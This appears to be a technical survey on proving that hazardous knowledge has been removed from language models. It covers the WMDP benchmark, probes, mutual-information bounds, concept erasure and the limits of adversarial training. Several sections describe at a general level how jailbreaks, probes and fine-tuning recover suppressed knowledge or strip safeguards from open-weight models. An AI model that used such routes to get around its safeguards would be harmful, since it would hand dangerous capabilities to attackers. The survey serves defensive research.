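# Information-theoretic guarantees for removing hazardous knowledge from trained models

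## Hazardous knowledge, unlearning and what a guarantee would say

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge, or no longer shows the influence of chosen training data. The field began with privacy. European law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database achieves little if a model has already memorised it. Researchers have since applied the same methods to hazardous knowledge. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person build a weapon or attack a computer network. Developers want to remove that knowledge without affecting the rest, so they usually work with two collections of text, a forget set whose effect they want gone and a retain set on which the model should perform as well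 as before.

Hazardous knowledge here means information specific enough to act on. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, list biological agents, chemical synthesis routes, cyberattack techniques and weapons design. The category has no sharp boundary, since knowledge of viral vectors could help someone modify a pathogen but also underlies gene therapy. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model that has unlearned one chemical synthesis may reconstruct it from the ordinary chemistry it retains. Privacy requests mostly avoid this problem because they concern particular records, whereas nobody can list every document that contributes to a capability.

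The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around this training. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for removing the knowledge instead, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks. But much of what is called unlearning may be closer to refusal than the name suggests. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim to suppress it, which leaves it in the model but keeps it out of the answers.

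Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues hold instead that hazardous knowledge calls for the strongest kind of forgetting they define, equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and they add that no method in their survey reliably achieves it. Much of this disagreement can be resolved by considering who holds the model. Suppression might be enough while the model stays on its developer's servers, but it is unlikely to be enough once outsiders have the weights.

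An open-weight model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it up, anyone can download and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these models are especially hard to safeguard. Users can switch off any filter that the developer ships alongside the model, so the only protection that stays with it is in the weights themselves. Users can also train the model further, and people have deliberately trained the safeguards out of thousands of open-weight text models now in circulation. Nobody can recall the copies, either. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

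### The WMDP benchmark

Developers need a test to check whether hazardous knowledge is gone, but a public test made of real weapons knowledge would itself be hazardous. The standard workaround is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind, which may be a precursor (published research on enhancing pathogens comes before designing new ones), a neighbour (chemistry just short of the sensitive part) or a component (one piece of a cyberweapon, such as the payload). Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

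The benchmark has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning through refusal rules, breaks down as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four answer choices, so blind guessing scores 25%. The goal of unlearning is to bring a model down to that score while hardly changing its scores on general tests. Capable models score far higher before unlearning. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick 86.4% on the biology questions and 76.5% on the chemistry questions.

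Li and colleagues checked the proxy by testing a small model, Zephyr-7B, on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish when building the benchmark. The model's accuracy on these private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one model and one domain.

The multiple-choice format also makes some questions answerable without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of a cybersecurity question that asks what the "max_len" flag does in LibFuzzer, a tool that looks for bugs by feeding programs odd inputs. A reader who has never heard of LibFuzzer could guess from the wording that the flag sets the maximum length of a test input. The paper also reports that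 the correct option is often the longest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, looked for biology questions that models could get right from the four options alone. Removing them left 868 of the 1,273 questions. A model with no knowledge of virology could therefore still score above the 25% expected from guessing on the full set.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the chemistry questions, cautions that a forced-choice score does not directly establish whether a model could help with a real chemical attack. Li and colleagues similarly cautioned that a model with a high score may have the facts but be unable to put them together in sequence. They were more confident about low scores, which they took as a sign that the model likely lacks the knowledge. That inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but much weaker for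 one that somebody has just trained to do badly on it.

### Weights, hidden states and outputs

A language model is a long sequence of arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, often billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. For each input, every layer of the network computes a fresh vector of numbers, its hidden state. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write the route from text to answer as a chain:

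context → hidden state → logits → next token

The context is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The network's last multiplication turns the final hidden state into logits, one score for each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these scores to probabilities, and the model draws the next token, its output, from them.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, in steps called updates that each change the weights slightly. A probe is a separate predictor that a researcher trains to read some variable, such as the correct answer to a question, from the model's hidden states without changing the model's weights. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but they may still contain it when a probe fails to find it.

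### Measuring information in bits

"The information is there" has an exact meaning, and two coins are enough to explain it. Toss a fair penny. Its entropy is the average uncertainty about how it lands:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With two outcomes at probability one half, this comes to 1 bit. Now suppose somebody sets down a dime so that it matches the penny 90% of the time, whichever way the penny fell. Anyone who sees only the dime can guess the penny fairly well, but not perfectly. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy, H(penny | dime) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

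I(penny; dime) = H(penny) − H(penny | dime) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

If the dime is a separate fair toss, the mutual information is zero, which happens only when the two coins are independent. If the dime always matches the other coin, the mutual information is the full 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the dime always shows the opposite face, since an observer who knows the pattern can work out one coin from the other. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove more generally that a reversible relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged.

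A model can score poorly on a test even when its answers contain full information about the correct ones. If the four answer letters on WMDP are equally common, the correct letter has an entropy of 2 bits. A model that always picks the letter after the correct one, going back to A after D, scores 0%, far below chance, but its output contains both bits.

The other tool is the data processing inequality. Let a nickel copy the dime, again with 90% reliability and without any look at the penny. The nickel then agrees with the penny 82% of the time, and the mutual information between them falls to about 0.32 bits. It could not have risen. In general, if Z depends on X only through Y, then

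I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing can lose information about the source, but it cannot add any. Applied to the last stretch of a language model with its weights held fixed, where S is whatever the developer wants gone, the inequality gives

I(S; next token) ≤ I(S; logits) ≤ I(S; hidden state)

If unlearning leaves the final hidden state with zero information about S, then nothing computed from that state has any either, whatever the sampling method, as long as prompts come from the same distribution. But the output can have no information about S even when the hidden states do. For example, a model that answers "A" to every four-option question scores 25% if the correct letters are equally common. Its output has no information about the correct letter, but its hidden states may hold the full two bits needed to identify it.

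The text of an exam question determines the correct answer, so a hidden state that merely preserves the wording has full information about the answer, as measured by mutual information. A toxicologist could recover the question from that state and solve it. Mutual information sets no limit on the decoder's skill, which is one reason to consider weaker standards that do.

### Three attackers

The first kind of attacker only queries the model. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) lets this attacker see only the text that comes back, while Li and colleagues also allow access to the logits. Li and colleagues' unlearning method, RMU, lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by one percentage point. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak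 prompts on a larger model, Yi-34B. The search broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. This was a limited test, as it used only one prompt from each of the two domains.

An attacker who can read a model's hidden states can train probes on them instead of relying on its output. Li and colleagues also tested for this. They trained linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, on half of the questions and scored them on the other half. The probes did barely better than chance at every layer. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially, but the evidence is too weak to support that. Reisizadeh and colleagues later trained probes that generate free text, and recovered a good deal of knowledge from models that had passed the usual output tests.

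An attacker can also fine-tune the unlearned model's weights, and short bursts of fine-tuning often bring the knowledge back. *Dual-Space Smoothness* describes an attacker who downloads the unlearned model, has a small part of the forget set, and never sees the model as it was before unlearning. Li and colleagues deliberately left fine-tuning out of their threat model, reasoning that a company that serves its own model can always apply unlearning as the last step before serving it. That argument is fair for closed models, but it leaves out the main threat to open-weight models.

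Others classify attackers differently. Shankar and colleagues, for instance, place between the query-only attacker and the one with full access an attacker who knows the model's architecture or knows that it has undergone unlearning. For a guarantee, the important distinction is between attackers who only read the model and those who modify it. The data processing inequality limits what anyone can learn from a fixed hidden state. Fine-tuning changes the function that computes the hidden state and brings in new data, so the inequality no longer limits the attacker. Casper and colleagues go further and say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a guarantee against this attacker can only concern how much data, how much computing and how many updates the attack requires.

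### The four parts of a guarantee

Take the claim "this model has unlearned virology". As it stands, it is neither true nor false, because it leaves four things open.

A guarantee has to name the variable removed. This might be the correct letter on a set of exam questions, the influence of a particular pile of documents, or the ability to answer any question in the field, and removing one does not imply that the others are removed. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that a convenient forget set can easily miss documents that contributed to the knowledge.

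A guarantee has to specify where in the model a variable is absent. The variable can be absent from the output but present in the hidden states, as with the model that always answers "A", or absent from one layer but present in the one before.

A guarantee would next need to specify the class of attackers it covers, and the probe results show how much depends on that choice. A text-writing probe can recover many of the answers from a model even when no linear probe can.

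The last component is the bound, which sets a maximum on what the attacker gets or a minimum on the resources the attacker must use. Xu and colleagues ask evaluators to fix their thresholds before judging success. This is sensible because almost any result looks like forgetting if the evaluator picks the threshold afterwards.

A claim that specifies all four could be proved. One example is I(correct answer; hidden state) = 0, where the variable is the correct answer, the place is a stated hidden state, the attackers are all possible decoders of that state, and the bound is zero bits. If the answer is one of four equally common letters, no decoder could then beat 25% accuracy. This is a very strong guarantee against someone who reads that hidden state, but it does not cover fine-tuning.

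Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, write down the counterpart for fine-tuning. Fix a class of released models and attack datasets, a family of attacks, and a level of loss (prediction error on the attack data) that counts as recovery. Let τ be the number of updates that the fastest attack in the family needs to reach that level. A certificate is a bound

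B(γ) ≤ τ

where γ is some statistic of the released model, and the bound must hold for every model and dataset in the class. If the model starts out above the recovery level, any successful attack takes at least one update, so a certificate is worth something only when B exceeds one. The family of attacks matters as much as the number. A proof that covers one optimiser at one step size does not bind an attacker who picks another. Nor does a count of updates include work done on the weights beforehand, unless the certificate prices that in separately.

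Even if a model withstands every attack in a benchmark, an untested attack may still work. A certificate covers all attacks in its class, including those nobody has tried, which makes it valuable for a release that can't be reversed. Researchers in fairness and privacy have proved guarantees of this kind for attributes such as gender, which are usually a single label with a few possible values, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible can't be reduced to such a label. This raises the question of which guarantees have been proved and whether any of them cover hazardous knowledge.

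## Statistical independence as the strictest standard of removal

The strictest meaning of "removed" comes from fairness and privacy research, where the usual aim is to hide an attribute such as gender from anyone who reads the vectors a model computes. Researchers in that field call the attribute a concept. Let A be the concept, X the input (a text, or a hidden state before any treatment) and Z the hidden state after treatment. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, define perfect erasure as

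I(Z; A) = 0

The strictest standard of removal requires the hidden state to be statistically independent of the concept. If the concept is gender, the hidden states for texts about women must have exactly the same distribution as those for texts about men.

If the hidden state Z is statistically independent of the concept, the data processing inequality guarantees that no decoder can extract any information about the concept from Z, however powerful the decoder is and even if it is invented after the model's release. An attacker can still use the base rate. If 90% of texts share one value of the concept, always guessing that value is right 90% of the time, but using Z can't improve on that.

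The guarantee holds only if the attacker has no other source of information about the concept. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) state this condition explicitly in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*. If two fair coins are tossed and Z records only whether they match, Z has no information about how the first one landed (A), but anyone who also sees the second coin can work out A. Similarly, a language model's hidden states at two different layers or tokens could each be independent of the concept but reveal it together. The Z in the guarantee therefore has to include everything the attacker can read.

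### The cost in lost information

A hidden state that is always the same vector satisfies I(Z; A) = 0, but it would make the model useless. What matters is how much information about the input can survive perfect erasure, and Chowdhury and colleagues derive an upper limit from an identity called the chain rule:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) − I(Z; A | X)

A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows", so I(Z; X | A) is what Z adds about the input for someone who already knows the concept. Perfect erasure makes the term I(Z; A) zero. The term I(Z; A | X) is zero as well, because the model computes Z from X alone, and so Z has nothing to add about the concept for someone who has X. That leaves

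I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A)

The inequality holds because Z cannot reduce uncertainty about the input by more than the amount that remains once the concept A is known. Equality holds when Z and A together determine the input exactly, in which case the treatment has removed only the concept.

Eight equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 8, have an entropy of 3 bits. If the concept A is whether the number is above 4, it carries 1 bit. Knowing A leaves four equally likely values for the input X, so H(X | A) is 2 bits. A model can keep both of these bits by giving the same hidden state to the two inputs in each of the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8. Each hidden state is then equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help in guessing the group, but it still identifies the pair. Perfect erasure can therefore keep 2 of the 3 bits in this example, but no more.

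### The privacy funnel

A developer who needs more than 2 bits has to accept some leakage. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, studied how to keep that leakage as small as possible, and named the problem the privacy funnel. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, illustrate it with Alice, who sends her film ratings to Bob to get recommendations but doesn't want him to learn her politics. Let ε(u) be the smallest possible leak, I(Z; A), when Z has to keep at least u bits about the input. Calmon and colleagues prove that

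max{0, u − H(X | A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X) / H(X)

Chowdhury and colleagues use the same bounds under the name "erasure funnel". The lower bound follows from the chain rule, since any information beyond H(X | A) must be about the concept. A crude strategy explains the upper bound. Releasing the whole input with probability u/H(X), and a blank otherwise, keeps u bits on average and leaks a fraction u/H(X) of the input's information about the concept.

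With eight inputs and u = 2.5 bits, the bounds put the smallest leak between 0.5 and 0.83 bits, and the exact value is 0.5. The developer can achieve this by tossing a coin for each input, releasing the full number on heads and only the pair on tails, which keeps 2.5 bits on average and leaks half a bit. Calmon and colleagues show that this method works whenever the input consists of the concept plus a part independent of it. The leak in this example is smaller than the upper bound, which Chowdhury and colleagues at one point describe as the minimum leak.

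The upper bound is also exact when the concept determines the input. In that case, any information Z keeps about the input is also information about the concept, so perfect erasure leaves Z with no information about the input.

All these quantities are averages. With the coin-toss strategy, a leak of half a bit means that the attacker learns the concept with certainty half of the time and learns nothing otherwise. An average leak of 0.01 bits could likewise mean complete disclosure for 1% of inputs. That may be tolerable when the secret is a person's film preferences, but it is much less tolerable for hazardous knowledge when a single correct answer is enough to do harm.

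### What the proofs assume

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible inputs and concept values, and more inputs than concept values. They also assume that no input is compatible with two values of the concept, so the inputs fall into disjoint groups, one for each value. Their method needs the probability of every input in each group. These assumptions are reasonable for erasing gender from a list of English word vectors, but much harder to meet for a language model's prompts, because there are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each one.

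The method maps every group onto one common distribution. This is easy if the groups have the same probabilities up to relabelling, as in the example with eight inputs. Now suppose that one group has two equally likely inputs, a and b, while the other has inputs c and d with probabilities of 75% and 25%. No one-to-one pairing makes the two groups look alike, and Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the limit H(X | A) is out of reach in such cases. Their argument is correct for deterministic maps, but a map that uses randomness can still reach the limit:

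| Hidden state | Probability in either group | Source in group one | Source in group two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | a | c |
| 2 | 25% | b | c |
| 3 | 25% | b | d |

Here b goes to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, while c goes to state 1 two-thirds of the time and to state 2 otherwise. Each state is equally common in both groups, so the state gives no information about the group, but anyone who knows both the state and the group can identify the input. The limit can therefore be attained in more cases than the paper suggests, although finding such a map still requires the exact probabilities.

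Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, where they knew these probabilities. It reached the limit for groups with matching distributions and left no measurable leak. Linear erasure methods, which protect only against linear decoders, kept a lot of information but leaked much of the concept. The team measured leaks by training a classifier, which gives only a lower bound on mutual information, so a reading of zero means only that this classifier detected no leak. They also tried to erase religion from an OpenAI model's vectors for online comments. Each vector has 3,072 numbers, and the team had to estimate the distributions from samples. Their method leaked less than the alternatives, but the proof no longer applied because it requires the true distributions.

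Even a correct proof holds only for the mix of inputs it assumes. In the earlier example of eight inputs in four pairs, if someone uses only inputs 1, 2, 7 and 8, the hidden states for the pairs 1–5 and 2–6 always mean "4 or below", and the other two always mean "above 4". The leak rises from zero to the full bit, even though the model hasn't changed.

Two recent papers relax some of these assumptions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce Z and another to reconstruct the input X from Z and the concept A. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, Z keeps exactly H(X | A) bits. The proof also assumes that everything else in the input is independent of A, which they describe as idealised. They note that training on finite data may not meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't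 certify the model they trained.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends perfect erasure to continuous vectors, where real groups overlap. The method predicts which group a vector belongs to and applies that group's transformation. Some predictions are wrong, which leaves the groups with slightly different distributions, so Saillenfest concludes that the method can't reach exact erasure in practice.

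### From bits to attacker error

When erasure is imperfect, a developer needs to know how often an attacker would guess correctly. Let H* = H(A | Z) be the uncertainty about the concept that remains for someone who has the hidden state. For a yes-or-no concept, Zhao, Tian and colleagues prove that any attacker's error rate satisfies

error ≥ H* / (2 log₂(6/H*))

The proof rests on Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. Suppose the attacker makes a guess, and somebody then announces whether it was right. For a yes-or-no concept, the guess and the announcement together settle the answer. So the uncertainty that the guess leaves about the concept can't exceed the entropy of the announcement. If the attacker is wrong with probability p, that entropy is

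h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The attacker computes the guess from Z, so the guess leaves at least as much uncertainty about the concept as Z does. Putting these together gives the binary form of Fano's inequality, h(p) ≥ H*. To get a limit on p itself, one has to invert h, which has no simple formula. Zhao, Tian and colleagues replace the inverse with an expression that is easier to compute but always smaller, and so their bound is looser:

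| Remaining uncertainty H* | Minimum error, binary Fano | Minimum error, Zhao and Tian's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 19% |
| 0.9 bits | 32% | 16% |
| 0.5 bits | 11% | 7% |
| 0.1 bits | 1.3% | 0.8% |

With a full bit of uncertainty left, the attacker is guessing a fair coin toss and is wrong half of the time. Binary Fano gives exactly this error rate, while the simplified bound guarantees only about 19%. A developer who wants a specific error rate is therefore better off inverting h numerically, which takes almost no time.

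Even the better bound can be well below the true error. In the coin-toss strategy, the attacker knows the concept on heads and has to guess on tails, so the true error rate is 25%. The remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, for which binary Fano guarantees an error rate of only 11%. The bound is lower because it has to hold for every way of leaking half a bit, including ways that are more useful to an attacker.

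The table also shows that a small leak in bits can be a large one in accuracy. If a balanced yes-or-no concept leaks a tenth of a bit, H* is 0.9, and an attacker could be right as often as 68% of the time. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) covers the general version, for concepts with any finite number of values. For m values it is

h(p) + p log₂(m − 1) ≥ H*

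If a question has four equally likely answers, a leak of a tenth of a bit could raise an attacker's accuracy from 25% to about 42%. A guarantee that a model leaks "almost no information" is therefore weak unless someone has calculated how much the leak could improve an attacker's accuracy.

Attackers may also care about something other than their error rate. Makhdoumi and colleagues show that, for any cost function with a finite range, a function of the mutual information I(Z; A) limits how much an attacker gains on average from seeing Z.

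Finding H* for a real model is harder. Zhao, Tian and colleagues tested their bound on census records, predicting income while hiding gender, age or education, and on face photographs, predicting gender while hiding age or ethnicity. The attackers' error rates stayed above the computed bound. This is useful evidence about those attackers, but it doesn't certify the method against all attackers, because the team did not know the true H* and used the prediction loss of the best attacker they had trained. A better attacker would have a lower loss, so this can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, and the computed bound may be higher than the one the theorem supports.

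### When a useful task depends on the concept

Developers mostly want to preserve performance on particular tasks, and have little interest in preserving information about the input as such. Let Y be the correct answer to a useful yes-or-no question, and let Err₀ and Err₁ be a model's error rates on it in the two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. Zhao, Tian and colleagues measure how exposed the concept is by the attacker's advantage, ADV. This is the largest difference that any decoder can achieve between how often it guesses "1" when A is 1 and how often it does so when A is 0. It is zero under perfect erasure and one when a decoder can always identify the concept. Their trade-off theorem is

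Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (d − √ADV)²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of correct answers in the two groups. It is 0 if "yes" is equally common in both and 1 if one group is all "yes" and the other all "no". The theorem applies when √ADV is at most d.

The proof applies the triangle inequality to the distance d between the correct answers in group 0 and those in group 1. The distance between the correct answers and the model's answers is at most √Err₀ in group 0 and √Err₁ in group 1, and the distance between the model's answers in the two groups is at most √ADV. These three bounds must add up to at least d, so if the developer reduces the attacker's advantage, the lower bound on √Err₀ + √Err₁ rises.

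A simpler argument gives a stronger bound for perfect erasure. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of inputs in one group and 20% in the other. A model that works from a hidden state independent of the group must answer "yes" equally often in both. Whatever that rate is, its distances from 80% and 20% add up to at least 60 percentage points. The error rate in each group is at least as large as the corresponding distance, so the two error rates also add up to at least 60 points. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound of this kind in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the gap, which is 30% here. The theorem with d gives a minimum of only about 14% for the sum of the two errors, but it also covers imperfect erasure.

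The same trade-off has an exact form in bits. Let Δ be the gap between the groups, 0.6 in this example. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, prove that if the input determines both Y and A, the most task information that can survive perfect erasure is

max I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

With two groups of equal size, this comes to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits. A hidden state can achieve this with three values, "yes", "no" and "unknown". In each group, it is correctly "yes" for 20% of inputs, correctly "no" for another 20%, and "unknown" for the remaining 60%. The correct answer for the "unknown" inputs is always "yes" in one group and always "no" in the other, so encoding it would reveal the group.

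Zhao, Dan and colleagues also solve the opposite problem, in which the developer keeps all the task information. The smallest possible leak is then I(A; Y), or about 0.28 bits in this example. An attacker who guesses the group from the answer to the useful question will be right 80% of the time.

In the extreme case, the useful question is the concept itself, so Δ is 1, H(Y) equals H(A), and the formula gives zero bits. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) analyzes this case in terms of errors. A model that can't tell the groups apart answers "yes" at the same rate r in both. Its error rate is r in the group where the answer is "no" and 1 − r in the group where it is "yes", so the two rates always sum to 1, as they would for random guessing. The general trade-off theorem guarantees only 0.5 here.

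This case matters for dual-use biology, where the concept to remove might be whether a given change helps a viral vector enter human cells. Someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous might need the answer, but so might a company developing a gene therapy. Perfect erasure would leave the company with nothing better than a guess. The proof holds for any way of computing Z, so no improvement in unlearning methods can change this.

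Most dual-use knowledge is less extreme. Two questions can concern the same virus and still have statistically independent answers, in which case Δ is zero and a hidden state can in principle keep all the information about one answer and none about the other. The loss of useful knowledge depends on how strongly the answers are related, so a developer can reduce it by removing a narrow concept, such as the answers to a specific set of dangerous questions, instead of the whole of virology. However, removing a narrower concept leaves more hazardous knowledge in place. Where the dangerous answer and the useful one are the same, the developer can only decide who gets access to it.

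## Adversarial and bottleneck training in fairness and privacy

Perfect erasure requires knowing the probability of every possible input, which nobody knows for real text or images. Researchers in fairness and privacy therefore train networks to approximate perfect erasure, mostly with one of two kinds of method. Adversarial training uses a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the first network's hidden state, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail. Bottleneck training limits how much information about the input reaches the hidden state. Both aim for I(Z; A) = 0, where Z is the hidden state and A is the attribute, but they differ greatly in how much assurance they give that I(Z; A) is close to zero.

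### Training against a critic

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, use four networks. An encoder turns the input X into the hidden state Z. From Z, a predictor estimates the useful answer Y, a decoder reconstructs the input, and a critic estimates the probability of each value of the attribute. If φ stands for the critic's weights and θ for all the other weights, the objective is

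min over θ, max over φ: r · L_rec(θ) + t · L_task(θ) − c · L_critic(θ, φ)

Each L is a loss, or measure of error, and r, t and c are the weights on the losses. The critic's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true value of the attribute. Because this loss is subtracted in the objective, maximising over φ makes the critic as accurate as possible, while minimising over θ changes the encoder so that the critic does badly. Without the other two losses, the encoder could defeat every critic by producing the same vector for every input.

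In practice, training updates the critic and the other networks on alternate batches of data. Edwards and Storkey call this a heuristic because they have no proof that it converges and think it unrealistic to expect the critic to reach its optimum. A critic that is too good also gives the encoder little signal to learn from. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by not updating the critic while its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%. Skipping these updates may help training, but it works against any guarantee, which would need the strongest critic possible.

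*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the critic is optimal for every encoder, training against its log-loss is the same as minimising I(Z; A), the mutual information between the representation Z and the sensitive attribute A. However, nobody can check whether a real critic is optimal.

### Compressing the hidden state

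Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, do without the critic. They train the encoder to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X) − λ I(Z; A)

The first term rewards information about the useful answer. The second penalises all information about the input, and the third adds a further penalty for information about the attribute. The weights β and λ scale the two penalties.

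All three terms depend on probability distributions that nobody knows, so Moyer and colleagues replace each with a variational bound, a limit that they can estimate with the help of a trained network. For the first term, they use the predictor's log-loss:

I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L_task

The entropy H(Y) is fixed, so reducing the predictor's loss raises this lower bound.

For the second term, the encoder adds random noise, so that each input x produces a bell-shaped distribution of hidden states, q(z|x), instead of a single vector. Choose any reference distribution p(z) that is the same for all inputs. Then

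I(Z; X) ≤ average over inputs of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. If every input produces the reference distribution, the KL term is zero and Z has no information about the input. Moyer and colleagues use the average of q(z|x) over all inputs as their reference, which makes the bound exact. They approximate the KL term by comparing the inputs in a batch pair by pair.

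The third term starts from the chain rule, which gives I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A). A decoder receives both Z and the attribute and reconstructs the input. If L_rec is now its log-loss, then

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; X) − H(X | A) + L_rec

The decoder receives the attribute as a separate input, so keeping it in Z as well adds to I(Z; X) without helping reconstruction. Training therefore favours hidden states that leave the attribute out.

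Moyer and colleagues drop the term H(X | A) because it depends only on the data, and a constant doesn't affect training. A guarantee does require its value, because without it a developer can see that the bound has fallen by 3 bits but can't tell whether it is now 2 bits or 0.02 bits.

### Lower and upper bounds on the leak

To guarantee that a leak is small, a developer needs an upper bound on it. A critic supplies a lower bound:

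I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) − L_critic

For an evenly split yes-or-no attribute, H(A) is 1 bit, and a critic that always answers "50%" has a loss of 1 bit. The inequality then guarantees only that the leak is at least zero, which is true of every hidden state.

For example, suppose Z consists of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and the attribute is whether they match. If the critic can only take a weighted sum of the two numbers and convert it to a probability, it minimizes its log-loss by predicting 50% every time. The measured leak is then zero, even though comparing the two numbers reveals the attribute with certainty.

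*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) shows that the critic's estimate of the leak falls short by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of the attribute given Z and the critic's probabilities. Adding this shortfall to the estimate would give a valid upper bound, but calculating the shortfall requires the true probabilities, and a developer who had those could calculate the leak directly.

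Even a large enough critic can fail, because the encoder changes throughout training. For example, an encoder could store a binary attribute in an easily readable form but swap the codes for its two values each time the critic learns them. The critic would keep failing, yet a new network could easily learn the code once the encoder stopped changing.

The bottleneck's KL term does give an upper bound. Everything Z reveals about the attribute comes by way of the input, so

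I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; X) ≤ average KL

This cap holds against every possible attacker, so nobody has to find the best one. But it also limits useful information. Song and colleagues therefore recommend this term to developers who value a true guarantee over a more informative hidden state, and the critic to those with the opposite priority.

A cap of 2 bits on I(Z; X) cannot certify the absence of a 1-bit attribute, since the whole attribute fits under it with a bit to spare. The eight equally likely inputs from the previous section show this. The attribute is again whether the number is above 4, so H(X | A) is 2 bits. Here are two hidden states that both have exactly 2 bits of information about the input:

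| Inputs that share a hidden state | Information about the input | Decoder's loss, L_rec | Moyer and colleagues' bound | Actual leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, 4 and 8 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 bit | 1 bit |

The KL cap is the same for both, although one hides the attribute completely and the other reveals it completely. Moyer and colleagues' bound distinguishes them. The bound is exact here because the example assumes the best possible decoder. A worse decoder would only make the bound too high, which is a safe error. But the calculation works only because H(X | A) is known to be 2 bits.

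A developer who relies on the KL cap alone has to set it well below 1 bit. By Fano's inequality, a cap of 0.1 bits would limit an attacker to 68% accuracy on an evenly split yes-or-no attribute. It would also limit the developer's own model to 68% accuracy on any evenly split yes-or-no task.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, avoid the unknown constant H(X | A) by estimating a lower bound on I(Z; X | A) directly. They test how well a scoring function can match an input to its own hidden state among hidden states from the same group. Subtracting this estimate from the KL cap gives an upper bound on the leak that can be calculated. But in their experiments they subtracted the estimate twice because that worked better, so the quantity they minimised was no longer an upper bound. A developer could still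 calculate the proper bound after training.

### What new attackers recovered

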